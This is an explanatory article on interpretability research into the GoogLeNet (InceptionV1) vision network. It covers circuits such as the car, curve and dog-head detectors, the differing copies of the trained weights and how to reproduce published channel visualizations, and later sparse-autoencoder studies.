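None of these 25 weights appears directly in the network, because a 1×1 convolution first reduces 4b's 512 channels to 24. Olah and colleagues multiply the two steps together. Let rₖ be the weight from the wheel detector to reduced channel k, and fₖ(p) the weight from that channel to the car detector at position p. The combined weight is

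w(p) = r₁ · f₁(p) + r₂ · f₂(p) + … + r₂₄ · f₂₄(p)

Suppose only two reduced channels matter, with r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = −0.2, and their weights at the bottom center are f₁ = 0.4 and f₂ = −0.1. The combined weight is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × (−0.1) = 0.22. It is positive, so a wheel there excites the car detector.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is an approximation because it ignores the ReLU between the two steps. In the example, a wheel on its own pushes the second reduced channel below zero. ReLU then sets that channel to 0, and the true effect is 0.20. The error could be much larger in a real network, where many inputs share the 24 channels.

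If the claim is right, the wheel detector's grid should have positive weights in the lower rows, and the window detector's grid should have them in the upper rows. Even then, "wheels plus windows" would be a poor description of the channel if many other inputs had equally large weights, so a reader would also need to compare the weights from the other channels of 4b. Olah and colleagues link to a third input, 4b:491, which OpenAI's one-sentence version leaves out.

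A stronger test is to predict the effect of a change and then check it. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. A reader could zero the 24 weights that carry the wheel detector's output into the 5×5 branch. This would also cut off the branch's other 63 channels from the wheel detector, but that doesn't affect a test of 4c:447 alone. The channel's response should fall for cars with visible wheels and hardly change for cars whose wheels are hidden. An even simpler test is to turn a photograph of a car upside down, which should lower the activation because the wheels are then above the windows.

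Olah and colleagues found that the next layer, 4d, spreads the information about cars over several channels, including 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417, that mostly detect other things, especially dogs. They interpret this as superposition, which would let the network save channels, since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. Readers using a catalog of pictures will find cars harder to follow through the network after 4c, because no single channel in 4d stands for them.

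### What still works in 2026

Lucid's original notebooks no longer run as written. They require TensorFlow 1, and Lucid doesn't support TensorFlow 2, according to its README. The notebooks relied on a command that switched Colab to the old version, but Colab has since dropped it, according to the README of a copy of Lucid that someone adapted to TensorFlow 2 for this reason. Some of the code is also in Python 2. For example, the code for the tutorial's strongest set of transformations adds ranges of numbers together in a way that causes an error in Python 3.

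The volunteers who maintained the library had warned that they could offer little technical support. In February 2020, Segalin reported in *no model.layers when loaded inceptionv1* that one of the notebooks failed after loading InceptionV1. Olah asked whether the installed version was out of date, but two versions gave the same error, and the discussion ended without a solution. The code was last changed in February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The owners archived the repository on April 10, 2024, so people can still read and copy the code but can't report problems or propose changes.

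Lucent is the obvious alternative for PyTorch users. Lim Swee Kiat made the first version, and Tom Lieberum later extended it and wrote documentation, according to the project's website. But the packaged version is old too. The piwheels page for *torch-lucent* lists nine releases, from May 2020 to version 0.1.8 on May 1, 2021. Its makers still described that last release as "pre-alpha", meaning an early version that may change or break.

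The maintainer of a modified copy of Lucent writes that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer works with Colab's default libraries. The copy is an attempt to repair the original and perhaps simplify it for teaching, and its first example is still mixed4a:476. A beginner in 2026 will probably need to install older versions of some libraries or use one of the repaired copies. The method itself still works, because it needs only a trained network and a program that can compute gradients for the pixels.

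OpenAI's announcement still linked to Microscope in August 2026, but that doesn't guarantee the site works. Papers that cite a channel by its Microscope link are safer if they also print the channel's picture and name the exact trained copy of the network.

Researchers continued to study GoogLeNet as the tools for it aged. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) follows features through the 5×5 branches of successive modules. For example, a feature for animal faces in module 4c draws on separate features in 4b for animals facing left and right. Others have built new catalogs, such as *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, which has pictures made with Lucid and up to 100 photographs for each of 2,560 channels in one version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and text.

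For GoogLeNet, the closest replacement is Inception V1 Microscope, a website by Akanksha Devkar that was running in August 2026. For each channel, it shows an optimized image and the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the channel most, each with a crop of the region most responsible for the activation. It covers only GoogLeNet and has no DeepDream images or tuning curves, but it has the two kinds of picture needed for the first part of the car test.

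Devkar's site covers 5,804 channels, including those in the early layers. GoogLeNet's published design has 5,808, with 320 in the three convolutional layers before the modules and 5,488 in the modules. Devkar probably used a trained copy that differs slightly from the published design.

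## How to tell the trained copies of GoogLeNet apart

The name GoogLeNet identifies an architecture, meaning the number of layers, their widths and the connections between them, but not the weights. Training the architecture again produces a different network, so channel 447 of module 4c, which responds to cars in one copy, may have nothing to do with cars in another. OpenAI joked about "five versions of InceptionV1" without listing them, but readers of visualization research are likely to come across at least five copies.

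### Why channel numbers don't carry over

Training doesn't tie a detector to a particular channel number, so the number it gets depends on the random starting weights. If someone swapped channels 446 and 447 of 4c, together with the weights in 4d that take them as input, the network would produce the same scores for every image, but the car detector would be channel 446 instead of 447.

A channel number corresponds to the same branch in every copy, but not necessarily to the same feature. The 5×5 branch of 4c, for example, always supplies channels 384 to 447. If a second copy also learned exactly one car detector, and it happened to be in that branch, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of being channel 447.

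### The five copies

The accuracies in this table are for ImageNet's validation photographs, and top-1 counts only the network's first guess.

| Copy | Source | Training data | Batch normalization | Top-1 / top-5 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe (BVLC) | Berkeley | ImageNet | No | 68.7% / 88.9% | Google's 2015 DeepDream code |
| Places205-GoogLeNet | MIT | Places205 | Presumably not | Not comparable | Many of Google's 2015 scenes |
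| inception5h | Google | ImageNet | No | Not documented | The 2016 notebook and, almost certainly, Lucid |
| TF-Slim | Google | ImageNet | Yes | 69.8% / 89.6% | Google's TensorFlow model code |
| torchvision | PyTorch | ImageNet | Yes | 69.8% / 89.5% | Lucent's guide |

The Caffe copy is a replication that Szegedy helped with, according to BAIR/BVLC. Guadarrama left out some of the random changes that Google's team had made to its training photographs, such as changes in lighting, scale and proportions. The training run took 60 passes through the photographs instead of 250. On a single central crop, the copy's top-5 error is 11.1%, about one percentage point worse than the 10.07% that Szegedy and colleagues reported for one network and one crop.

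Others had trouble reproducing the original. In *Where is pretrained GoogLeNet model*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, one participant had tried a couple of years earlier and thought "we could never reproduce original googlenet". Another replied that researchers had been using the Caffe copy instead. High accuracy doesn't show that a copy has the original weights, since MindCV, a collection of vision networks, includes a retrained GoogLeNet with a reported top-1 accuracy of 72.68%, higher than any copy in the table.

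The Places copy learned a different task, classifying scenes. MIT CSAIL built its training set, Places205, from 2,448,873 images in 205 scene categories, so the network has no classes for dog breeds. Mordvintsev and colleagues labeled the pictures they made with it "Places205-GoogLeNet" in their gallery. They also used a network trained on places for the example picture in their July code announcement, so readers who ran the released notebook with its default network could not have reproduced it.

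MIT offered its networks for academic research and education, whereas the Caffe copy was unrestricted. In July 2015, Google put its own pictures under a Creative Commons license but added that those based on MIT's network also needed MIT's permission. There is also a GoogLeNet trained on a different dataset, Places365, so the name "Places GoogLeNet" is ambiguous too. ProGamerGov (2020) converted both places networks to PyTorch in *pytorch-places*, and MathWorks' *Deep Learning Toolbox Model for Places365-GoogLeNet Network* provides the Places365 one for MATLAB.

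### Is Lucid's InceptionV1 the inception5h copy?

Google distributed its TensorFlow copy as inception5h.zip, with little explanation. Pedersen named the network after the file and complained in *TensorFlow Tutorial #14* that the developers had "(as usual) neglected to document their work". Pedersen used it because it accepted images of any size and seemed to make prettier pictures than Inception V3. It is unclear whether inception5h was one of the seven networks that won the 2014 contest.

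The 2016 notebook that izgzhen copied downloads this file, whose weights differ from the Caffe copy's. Several details suggest that Lucid loads the same network:

- The notebook's layer names, such as mixed3b_1x1_pre_relu, follow the same pattern as Lucid's mixed4a_pre_relu.
- Pedersen's list of layers includes conv2d2, which is also Lucid's name for the third convolutional layer.
- The notebook subtracts 117 from every pixel value, so its inputs run from −117 to 138. Lucid's guide to importing networks gives this unusual range as one of its examples.

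Batch normalization is another clue. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, from the Distill series on circuits, notes that the network predates the adoption of batch normalization. That fits inception5h and rules out the TF-Slim copy, which uses it.

The evidence that the two copies are the same network is strong but indirect, since Google could have trained a second network with the same code. Comparing the first layer in both files would settle the question. That layer has 9,408 weights (64 filters of 7×7×3), and two separate training runs would not arrive at the same values. If the copies match, the channel numbers in *Feature Visualization* and OpenAI Microscope most likely refer to inception5h, since both used Lucid or the code it grew out of.

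### The TF-Slim and torchvision copies

In the version of GoogLeNet for TF-Slim, a library for defining networks in TensorFlow, TensorFlow (2016) named the inception modules Mixed_3b to Mixed_5c. The letter "a" in each group is used for the pooling step before the modules, so every module's letter is one later than in the other copies. For example, Mixed_4c is module 4b in the other copies, and their 4c is Mixed_4d.

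This mistake is easy to miss. Someone who asks for channel 447 of Mixed_4c gets a channel from 4b with no error message, because 4b and 4c both have 512 channels. The channel also comes from the same branch, since the pooling branch supplies the last 64 channels in 4a, 4b and 4c, which makes channel 447 the last one in the 5×5 branch in all three.

The copy in torchvision, PyTorch's collection of vision networks, probably has the same weights as TF-Slim's. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* describes the weights as "ported from the original paper", but the paper doesn't contain the weights. An older version of the code described the network as "ported from TensorFlow".

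The two designs also depart from the paper in the same ways. Both use 3×3 filters in the branch that should have 5×5 ones, and a 2×2 window instead of a 3×3 one in the last pooling step between modules. Both take pixel values between −1 and 1. OpenVINO lists accuracies of 69.81% and 89.61% for the TensorFlow copy under *googlenet-v1-tf*, each less than a tenth of a percentage point above PyTorch's 69.778% and 89.530%. If the weights are the same, the five copies contain only four sets of weights, and channel numbers carry over between the TensorFlow and PyTorch copies.

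A comment in PyTorch's code describes the 3×3 filters as "a known bug". Changing the filter size in the code would not fix the trained copy, because a 5×5 filter needs 25 weights for each pair of channels and the download contains only nine. In module 4c, the smaller filter reaches 16 pixels from its center instead of 32. Anyone using this copy to check whether a car detector takes input from a wheel detector would find a grid of nine weights instead of the 25 in the network Olah and colleagues studied.

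The other large change is that torchvision's GoogLeNet has batch normalization. It also leaves out the original's local response normalization. Vo (2019) had been looking for a GoogLeNet two years earlier, to make a fair comparison with published results, and when torchvision added one, asked on the forum, "how come it has BatchNorm layers?"

The parameter counts confirm these differences. Wolfram's *Inception V1 Trained on ImageNet Competition Data* lists 6,998,552 parameters, which fits the published design. Replacing the 5×5 filters with 3×3 ones removes 16 weights for every pair of channels they connect, or 380,928 in total. Batch normalization gives each of the 7,280 filters two learned numbers in place of the single constant that the original adds to its output. The result is

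6,998,552 − 380,928 + 7,280 = 6,624,904

which is exactly the number PyTorch lists. It excludes the two auxiliary classifiers. A newer library, also called Lucid but different from Google's, lists 13.0 million parameters for the same weights. The auxiliary classifiers in PyTorch's code have 6,379,984 parameters, so including them gives 13,004,888. PyTorch warns that they are "NOT pretrained", so pictures of their channels would show nothing the network had learned.

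### How to reproduce a published channel

Two copies can need different layer names and input values. The last column of this table shows the value each network should receive for a pixel whose red value is 200 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Copy | Name of module 4c | Color order | Red value of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe (BVLC) | inception_4c/output | Blue, green, red | 78 |
| inception5h | mixed4c | Red, green, blue | 83 |
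| TF-Slim | Mixed_4d | Red, green, blue | 0.57 |
| torchvision | inception4c | Red, green, blue | 1.31, which the network converts to 0.57 |

The Caffe value comes from *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which subtracts 122 from red. OpenVINO's *googlenet-v1* subtracts 123, a difference too small to matter. The average color depends on the training set, so the Places copy needs different numbers. *neural-dream* (ProGamerGov, 2020), a DeepDream program for PyTorch, keeps separate files for the Caffe, Places and inception5h copies and lets users set the average color.

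To check a claim such as "4c:447 detects cars", a reader can follow these steps:

1. **Identify the weights.** The code that loads the network is better evidence than the name in the paper. If a paper used Google's Lucid or Microscope, start with inception5h. For the Caffe copy, BAIR/BVLC publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the file, which shows whether a download is the right one.
2. **Translate the layer name.** Count the modules from 3a instead of trusting the letters. Also check whether the published picture used values from before or after ReLU.
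3. **Match the input values.** Lucid warns that a wrong range is the most common cause of faulty visualizations, because the code still runs.
4. **Make the picture and compare it.** Use the published settings and several random starts, then do the same for two or three other channels from the same paper.

The third step is easy to get wrong. A program that gives inception5h values from −1 to 1 reduces the contrast more than a hundredfold, so the network receives an almost uniformly gray image for every photograph. Torchvision turns on the conversion from 1.31 to 0.57 automatically when the user requests the trained weights through the standard function. Someone who builds the network first and loads the weights file by hand has to turn it on with the transform_input setting.

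A picture can fail even when the weights and input values are right. In Lucent's guide, which uses the torchvision copy, channel 476 of module 4a produced a plain gray image when the random transformations were switched off. The same setting gave the highest score in the tutorial for Google's Lucid. Lucent's developers think the optimizer couldn't find a better image nearby, and starting from stronger noise solved the problem. ReLU may have contributed, because Lucent's guide uses the channel's values after ReLU, while Lucid's tutorial uses the values before it.

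The kind of failure often points to its cause:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Gray or noisy images for every channel | Wrong input values |
| A gray image for a few channels | No response to the starting image |
| The right shapes with red and blue exchanged | Wrong color order |
| A clear image of a different subject | Different weights or the wrong module |
| The right subject in a different arrangement | A different random start or different settings |

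A clear image of a different subject is the easiest result to misread, because it looks like evidence against the published claim. If none of the other channels from step 4 match their published pictures, the reader probably has the wrong copy or module. If they all match, the reader should check the channel number and then question the claim.

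## How Google Brain and OpenAI built on the same network

From 2018 to 2021, researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, published a series of studies of GoogLeNet. Each study reused pictures, code or findings from earlier ones, and the researchers identified most of what they reused.

### Explaining how one photograph gets its label

In March 2018, Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used the 2017 catalog of channel pictures to explain how the network classified one photograph. Google described the work as continuing "the original line of research behind DeepDream". The work began with demonstrations that Mordvintsev built in 2015, and in early 2017 Olah added attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to its output.

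A layer's response to a photograph of a Labrador retriever is a list of channel numbers and activations. The team replaced each channel number with the channel's picture and put the strongest activations first, so the list showed things like floppy ears, snouts and fur. They called this a semantic dictionary. They preferred pictures to words because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ in how long and droopy the ears are, and a single label would hide the difference.

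A channel can be very active and still have little effect on the answer. The team estimated a channel's contribution to a class score S by multiplying its activation a by the rate at which the score rises with it:

contribution = a · ∂S/∂a

Suppose a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 4, and each extra unit of activation raises the Labrador score by 0.5. Its contribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A grass detector with an activation of 10 and a rate of 0.01 contributes only 0.1. These estimates are exact if the rate stays the same as the activation falls to zero. That is nearly true between neighboring layers but may not be when many layers separate the channel from the score.

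GoogLeNet also needed a fix for the checkerboard pattern in its gradients, because attribution works on one fixed photograph and can't average out the pattern with random shifts as DeepDream does. Normally, the largest activation in a pooling window receives the whole gradient. The team instead divided the gradient in proportion to the activations, so in a window with activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first gets 75% and the second 25%. The next study of GoogLeNet used the same fix.

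### A map of a million activations

A semantic dictionary describes one photograph at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of everything a layer can represent. They made one as follows:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and record the activations at one random position in each. In module 4c, that gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
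2. Arrange the lists on a flat map with UMAP, a program that puts similar lists close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Make an image for each average by optimization, and label it with the class it supports most.

Carter and colleagues made the images with the method from *Feature Visualization* and the labels with the 2018 attribution method. They added the million samples and the averaging, and they also changed the objective. The usual objective is the dot product h · v, where v is the average for a cell and h is the list of activations that the new image produces. This can reward strong activations in the wrong proportions, so they multiplied it by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. The cosine is 1 when the proportions match exactly and smaller otherwise.

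In the map of 4c, animal heads fill one corner, and elsewhere rocky ground blends into beaches and then water. The map of 4d has separate regions for windows, cranes and water, which the network combines to recognize a fireboat. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the water helps separate the two classes.

One region near the end of the network supports both "great white shark" and "baseball", apparently because a baseball's red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to great white shark. They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs from the relevant class. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, or half the time when placed in the best corner at the best size. Computer-optimized patches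 work far more reliably, but people found these by reading the map, so their success is evidence that the map shows something real about the network.

Carter and colleagues tested the patches only on GoogLeNet. They also warned that atlases of two slightly different networks are so hard to compare that a reader learns little from seeing both. Someone who switched networks would therefore have had to study the new atlas from scratch.

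### Olah's move to OpenAI

Olah left Google for OpenAI in 2018 and led its interpretability team until 2020, according to Fortune (2026). The atlas was a joint project between researchers at the two companies. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* credits Google researchers as collaborators, and Carter (2019), then a software engineer at Google, credited colleagues at OpenAI in a blog post. *Zoom In*, published a year later, had six authors, all at OpenAI, including Carter and Schubert, who had helped write Lucid.

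Google had already made GoogLeNet's weights and Lucid public, so the researchers could easily keep using both at OpenAI. Mordvintsev was not one of the six researchers, but Olah and colleagues wrote that all their work on the network was "indebted" to his early explorations.

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits series on how each channel computes its response. Attribution explains the response to one photograph, while the weights between two channels are the same for every photograph. But those weights mean little until someone knows what both channels detect. The pictures from 2017 and the collections of photographs showed what the channels detect, and the Circuits team used that knowledge to interpret the weights. Olah had started trying this in 2018.

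The team's best-studied example was a group of channels in 3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these channels detect curves:

- optimized images
- photographs that activate the channels
- responses to drawn curves
- responses to photographs as they rotate
- the weights that build the channels from simpler detectors
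- the use that later layers make of them
- a replacement with weights set by hand

The incoming weights follow the shape of the curve. An early detector for small curves has positive weights along the line of the larger curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights there. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reported that channels with weights set by hand responded much like the trained ones across a range of sizes and orientations. Building a detector by hand is the most demanding of the seven tests, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce one that works.

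### Sorting 1,056 channels into families

The series also included an overview of early vision that covers GoogLeNet's first five layers. It grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time on every channel in the network. The team started with the layers nearest the input because they have fewer channels and their circuits are only a few layers deep.

| Layer | Channels | Some of the families |
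|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges, color contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of exact position |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, black and white |
| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, fur, spirals, crude heads |

A family is a set of channels that detect versions of the same thing, such as curves at different angles. To assign a channel to a family, the team looked at its optimized image, the photographs that activate it, and its weights from the previous layer and into the next one. Readers can click on any channel to see the 50 channels it connects to most strongly on either side, which lets them check whether the published circuits are typical.

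Using several kinds of evidence mattered because correlation with a label can mislead. Channel 372 of layer 3b correlates best with cats, but it seems to detect left-pointing whiskers. A whole-cat detector would be surprising so early in the network.

Many channels got a few minutes of attention, while some later got an article of their own. Even at five minutes each, studying 1,056 channels takes 88 hours.

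### How the black-and-white detector works

One of the simplest circuits in the overview belongs to a channel in 3a that responds where a picture has no color. Nearly all its large weights are negative, and they come from color detectors in earlier layers. In simplified form, it computes

output = ReLU(b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the activations of the color detectors, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the sizes of the negative weights. When there is no color, the output needs a positive term to rise above zero. This version uses a constant, b, though small positive weights from other channels could help.

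Take b = 1, a red detector with w₁ = 0.8 and a blue detector with w₂ = 0.5:

1. On a gray patch, both color detectors are at 0, so the output is 1.
2. On a strongly red patch with c₁ = 2, the sum is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and ReLU sets the output to 0.
3. If the patch also contains blue, the sum falls further and the output is still 0.
4. On a patch with a faint red tint and c₁ = 0.5, the output is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

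The channel therefore responds when there is neither red nor blue, which in logic is NOT (red OR blue). The faint tint shows that the response is graded. The circuit also depends on the color detectors together covering every color, since a color that none of them detected would count as gray.

Earlier layers mostly compare a color with its near-opposite, such as blue with yellow. From layer 3a on, many channels compare a color with no color. The team suggested that this helps the network recognize black-and-white photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet classes than in others. A channel elsewhere in the network responds to black-and-white portraits.

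### The team's doubts about the families

Olah's team called the families "ad-hoc, human defined collections". They suspected that some reflected real groups inside the network, but they described many others as categories of convenience or ones in which they had little confidence.

Some names describe what a channel looks like better than what the network does with it. The triangle detectors in 3a respond to triangles, but later layers often seem to use them just to find places where several edges meet. In 3b, many channels don't fit well into any family. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting a part of an animal but still respond to many other things.

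### Do other networks learn the same features?

*Zoom In* proposed a claim called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If every vision network learned different features instead, a catalog of GoogLeNet's features would be of little use to anyone studying another network.

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for this "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of simple features, mainly curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG19, Inception V3 and residual networks. They had also seen them in networks trained on photographs of places and in plain convolutional networks newly trained on ImageNet.

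That list covers a good range of architectures, but only for simple features in early layers. Similar activations also wouldn't prove that two networks share a feature, because detectors for different features, such as fur and whole dogs, respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues said that a proper test would require characterizing several features, finding them in many networks, and then showing that the same weights connect them. They added that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few networks of particular importance to society.

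Later studies compared features across networks more systematically. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one sparse autoencoder learned a shared set of concepts from several vision networks. The first 200 concepts, which included colors, bolts and dogs' faces, were active in the different networks together 60% to 80% of the time. Another group appeared mainly in some of the networks.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared 162 networks. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through each network and measured which photographs produced similar responses, usually in the layer just before the output. They then broke each network's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions, each roughly a group of related photographs, such as animals or red things. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared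 in the other networks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeating the analysis on a single network gave about 0.84. Most networks had some dimensions that were widely shared and others that were mostly their own. Differences in architecture, training data and size did not explain which dimensions were shared. The more widely shared dimensions tended to be easier for people to interpret. Raters found no pattern in 4% of the most shared dimensions, compared with 78% of the least shared.

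This is encouraging for people who study GoogLeNet, because the features they can interpret are probably the most likely to appear in other networks. But the less shared dimensions accounted for as much of each network's pattern of similarities as the shared ones did, so a large part of any network may be unique to it. Both studies also compared only what networks respond to, and there is still much less evidence that analogous circuits form, with similar weights between similar features.

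### What sparse autoencoders found in the early layers

Polysemantic channels had blocked much of the Circuits work, because the weights between two channels are hard to interpret if each channel has several meanings. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, went back to the same five layers with sparse autoencoders. These describe a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

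Each d is a fixed combination of channels, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalizes large values of f, so only a few features are active at a time. Gorton allowed between two and eight times as many features as channels.

The curve detectors were a good test because people knew so much about them. *Curve Detectors*, another article in the Circuits series, reports that the curve channels together cover every orientation. Gorton drew the same kind of test curves and found features that matched the known channels, plus others at orientations where no channel responded strongly. So the original channels spanned the full range of orientations, but with gaps between them.

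Gorton also split up some channels that had puzzled the Circuits team. Channel 359 of 3b responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder divided it into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover feature that still responded to both angles. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the leftover feature shrank and the two simple detectors grew, which suggests that the double curve was a flaw in the decomposition. Channel 44 of conv2d1, which had not fit any family, turned out to mix brightness gradients at several angles with color contrasts and edges.

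Gorton presented these as examples and didn't measure how often such splits succeed. In 3a and 3b, Gorton had trained each autoencoder on one branch, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch with the best filter size. But when Gorton later trained one on the whole of 3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch.

During this work, Gorton also compared Lucent's copy of GoogLeNet with the TensorFlow original and found small mistakes in the copy's local response normalization. These mistakes significantly changed the network's behavior.

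### Testing the families, and the circle behind the curves

Gorton (2024) returned to layer 3b a few months later in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, and chose GoogLeNet because earlier work had already described its early layers well. The method showed the network each photograph in 32 versions, at 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. It then learned features that predict the responses to all 32 versions from the response to the original.

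When Gorton grouped features that were rotated or mirrored copies of each other, the groups largely matched the feature families described in 2020. An ordinary sparse autoencoder separated these families less clearly. The method also measured each feature's symmetry. A line detector matches itself after half a turn, while a curve detector matches itself only after a full turn.

This partly addresses the team's doubt about whether the families are real, since the grouping came from the network's responses and not from a person sorting pictures. But the method looks for rotated copies, so it favors families of that kind and provides little evidence about looser ones such as textures.

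In 2025, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* extended the approach to modules 4a to 4e. Up to 90% of an ordinary autoencoder's features may never become active. The k-sparse version keeps the 32 strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Many animal features were weighted toward the 5×5 branches, including one in 4c with about 40% of its length there. How notable this is depends on the measure. A feature spread evenly over all 512 channels would have 35% of its length in the branch's 64 channels, but only 12.5% of its squared length.

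In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) questioned whether separate curve detectors are the right description. Nick Cammarata, who did much of the original work on curves, is a coauthor. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction, so it needs many features to cover all the angles of a curve. Fel and colleagues let one feature use a block of up to 16 directions. A single block then responded to curves at every angle, and the angle corresponded to a position on a closed loop.

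The loop combines several wave patterns. The first repeats after a full turn, the second after half a turn and the third after a third of a turn, and together they account for 89% of the block's variation. The extra patterns help explain how a channel can be selective. A channel that read only the first would still respond at 71% of its maximum to a curve turned 45 degrees away from its favorite angle, because cos 45° is 0.71. If it added the first three in equal parts, the response there would be zero:

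cos 45° + cos 90° + cos 135° = 0.71 + 0 − 0.71 = 0

On this view, the channels described in 2020 and the extra features described in 2024 all respond to parts of the same loop, and the gaps between the channels are just angles to which no channel responds. Fel and colleagues call the loop previously undiscovered, but in 2024 Gorton had already mentioned evidence that the curve features form a continuous shape. The new work adds a way to recover that shape as one feature and measure what it consists of.

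### From GoogLeNet to CLIP and language models

OpenAI's interpretability team had begun studying CLIP by the time Olah left the company in 2020. Fortune names the CLIP project as the second of his two major ones there, after Circuits. The team found channels that respond to a single idea in any form, such as Spider-Man in a photograph, a drawing or written text. *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you* (Kahn, 2021) reported on OpenAI's progress in this area on March 4, 2021, only five weeks after *Curve Circuits* came out, so the two lines of work overlapped.

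Olah went on to Anthropic, where work shifted mainly to language models. In 2021 he and others there published a theory of circuits in transformers, the architecture behind those models, and a study of superposition followed in 2022. In 2023, several groups used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in language models, and Gorton saw this as a chance to "return to the original project" of understanding GoogLeNet. The idea that features share channels had come partly from GoogLeNet's car and dog detectors, and sparse autoencoders now helped to separate such features in that network.

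Since then, researchers have mostly used GoogLeNet to test new methods. Fel and colleagues started with it because they knew roughly what a working method should find in it, then applied their method to DINOv3, a newer vision network, and to the image generator SDXL. People outside the large companies can also study GoogLeNet. Gorton described the second 2024 study as independent work, and the 2025 study of modules 4a to 4e has a single author, at a community college in San Diego.

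## Whether GoogLeNet is a good network to choose

A researcher might choose GoogLeNet for its moderate size, its lack of residual connections, its training on ImageNet or the clear pictures its channels produce. Google's engineers gave no reason for using it in 2015, and the published reasons all came more than two years later.

| Possible reason | Who gave it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures | Olah, Satyanarayan and their coauthors, in Distill | March 2018 |
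| Moderate size | The Circuits team at OpenAI | 2020 |
| No residual connections | Apparently nobody, though the Circuits team later raised a related problem with ResNets | April 2021 |
| ImageNet training | Apparently nobody | |

Reasons for using GoogLeNet can still be good even if they were found after it was chosen. Olah's team could also have switched networks when it began studying circuits in 2018, since Lucid could load others. But by then the team had a full catalog of GoogLeNet's channels and about three years of experience with them, so it would have had reason to stay with GoogLeNet even if another network were slightly better.

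### Size and training data

The Circuits team estimated that GoogLeNet has around 10,000 neurons and thought a group could work through them all. The published design has fewer, with 7,280 filters (including the 1×1 reductions) and 1,000 class scores. One person spending five minutes on each filter would need about 607 hours, or 15 working weeks. ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, has 26,560 filters and would take more than a year at the same pace.

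Size is a weaker argument against VGG-16. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but about 124 million of them are in three fully connected layers at the end, where every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Its convolutional layers have 4,224 channels, fewer than GoogLeNet's. Someone interested in visual features could study only the convolutional layers.

The usual copies of AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 also learned from ImageNet, so the training data can't favor GoogLeNet over them. The data do affect what researchers find, mainly because of the dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four layers of GoogLeNet. One set of channels detects heads facing left, a mirrored set detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later channels combine the two. If L and R are the activations of an early left detector and an early right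 detector, a simplified version is

L′ = ReLU(L − R)

R′ = ReLU(R − L)

head = L′ + R′

For a dog facing left, L might be 3 and R might be 1, so L′ is 2, R′ is 0 and the head detector receives a total of 2. A dog facing right gives the same total. A jumble of eyes and fur that activates both early detectors at 3 gives a total of 0. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, because the network could have simply detected the jumble.

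A network trained to distinguish fewer dog breeds might never have learned a dog-recognition circuit as elaborate as GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet is therefore a good network in which to look for sophisticated circuits, but a poor one for estimating how much of a typical vision network deals with animals.

### What a residual connection changes

The argument about residual connections is mainly about weights. In GoogLeNet, each channel is a weighted sum of channels in the previous layer, followed by ReLU. Someone who understands the channels in module 4b and the weights from them into 4c knows nearly everything that determines the activations in 4c.

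Take three layers with one channel each, and call the activations x, y and z. In a plain chain, the layers might compute

y = 0.5x

z = 2y

Multiplying the two weights gives the whole effect of x on z, which is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a shortcut around each layer and the same weights, the calculation becomes

y = x + 0.5x = 1.5x

z = y + 2y = 3y = 4.5x

The signal now reaches z by four paths:

| Path from x to z | Contribution |
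|---|---|
| Both weights | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| The weight 0.5, then a shortcut | 0.5 |
| A shortcut, then the weight 2 | 2 |
| Both shortcuts | 1 |
| Total | 4.5 |

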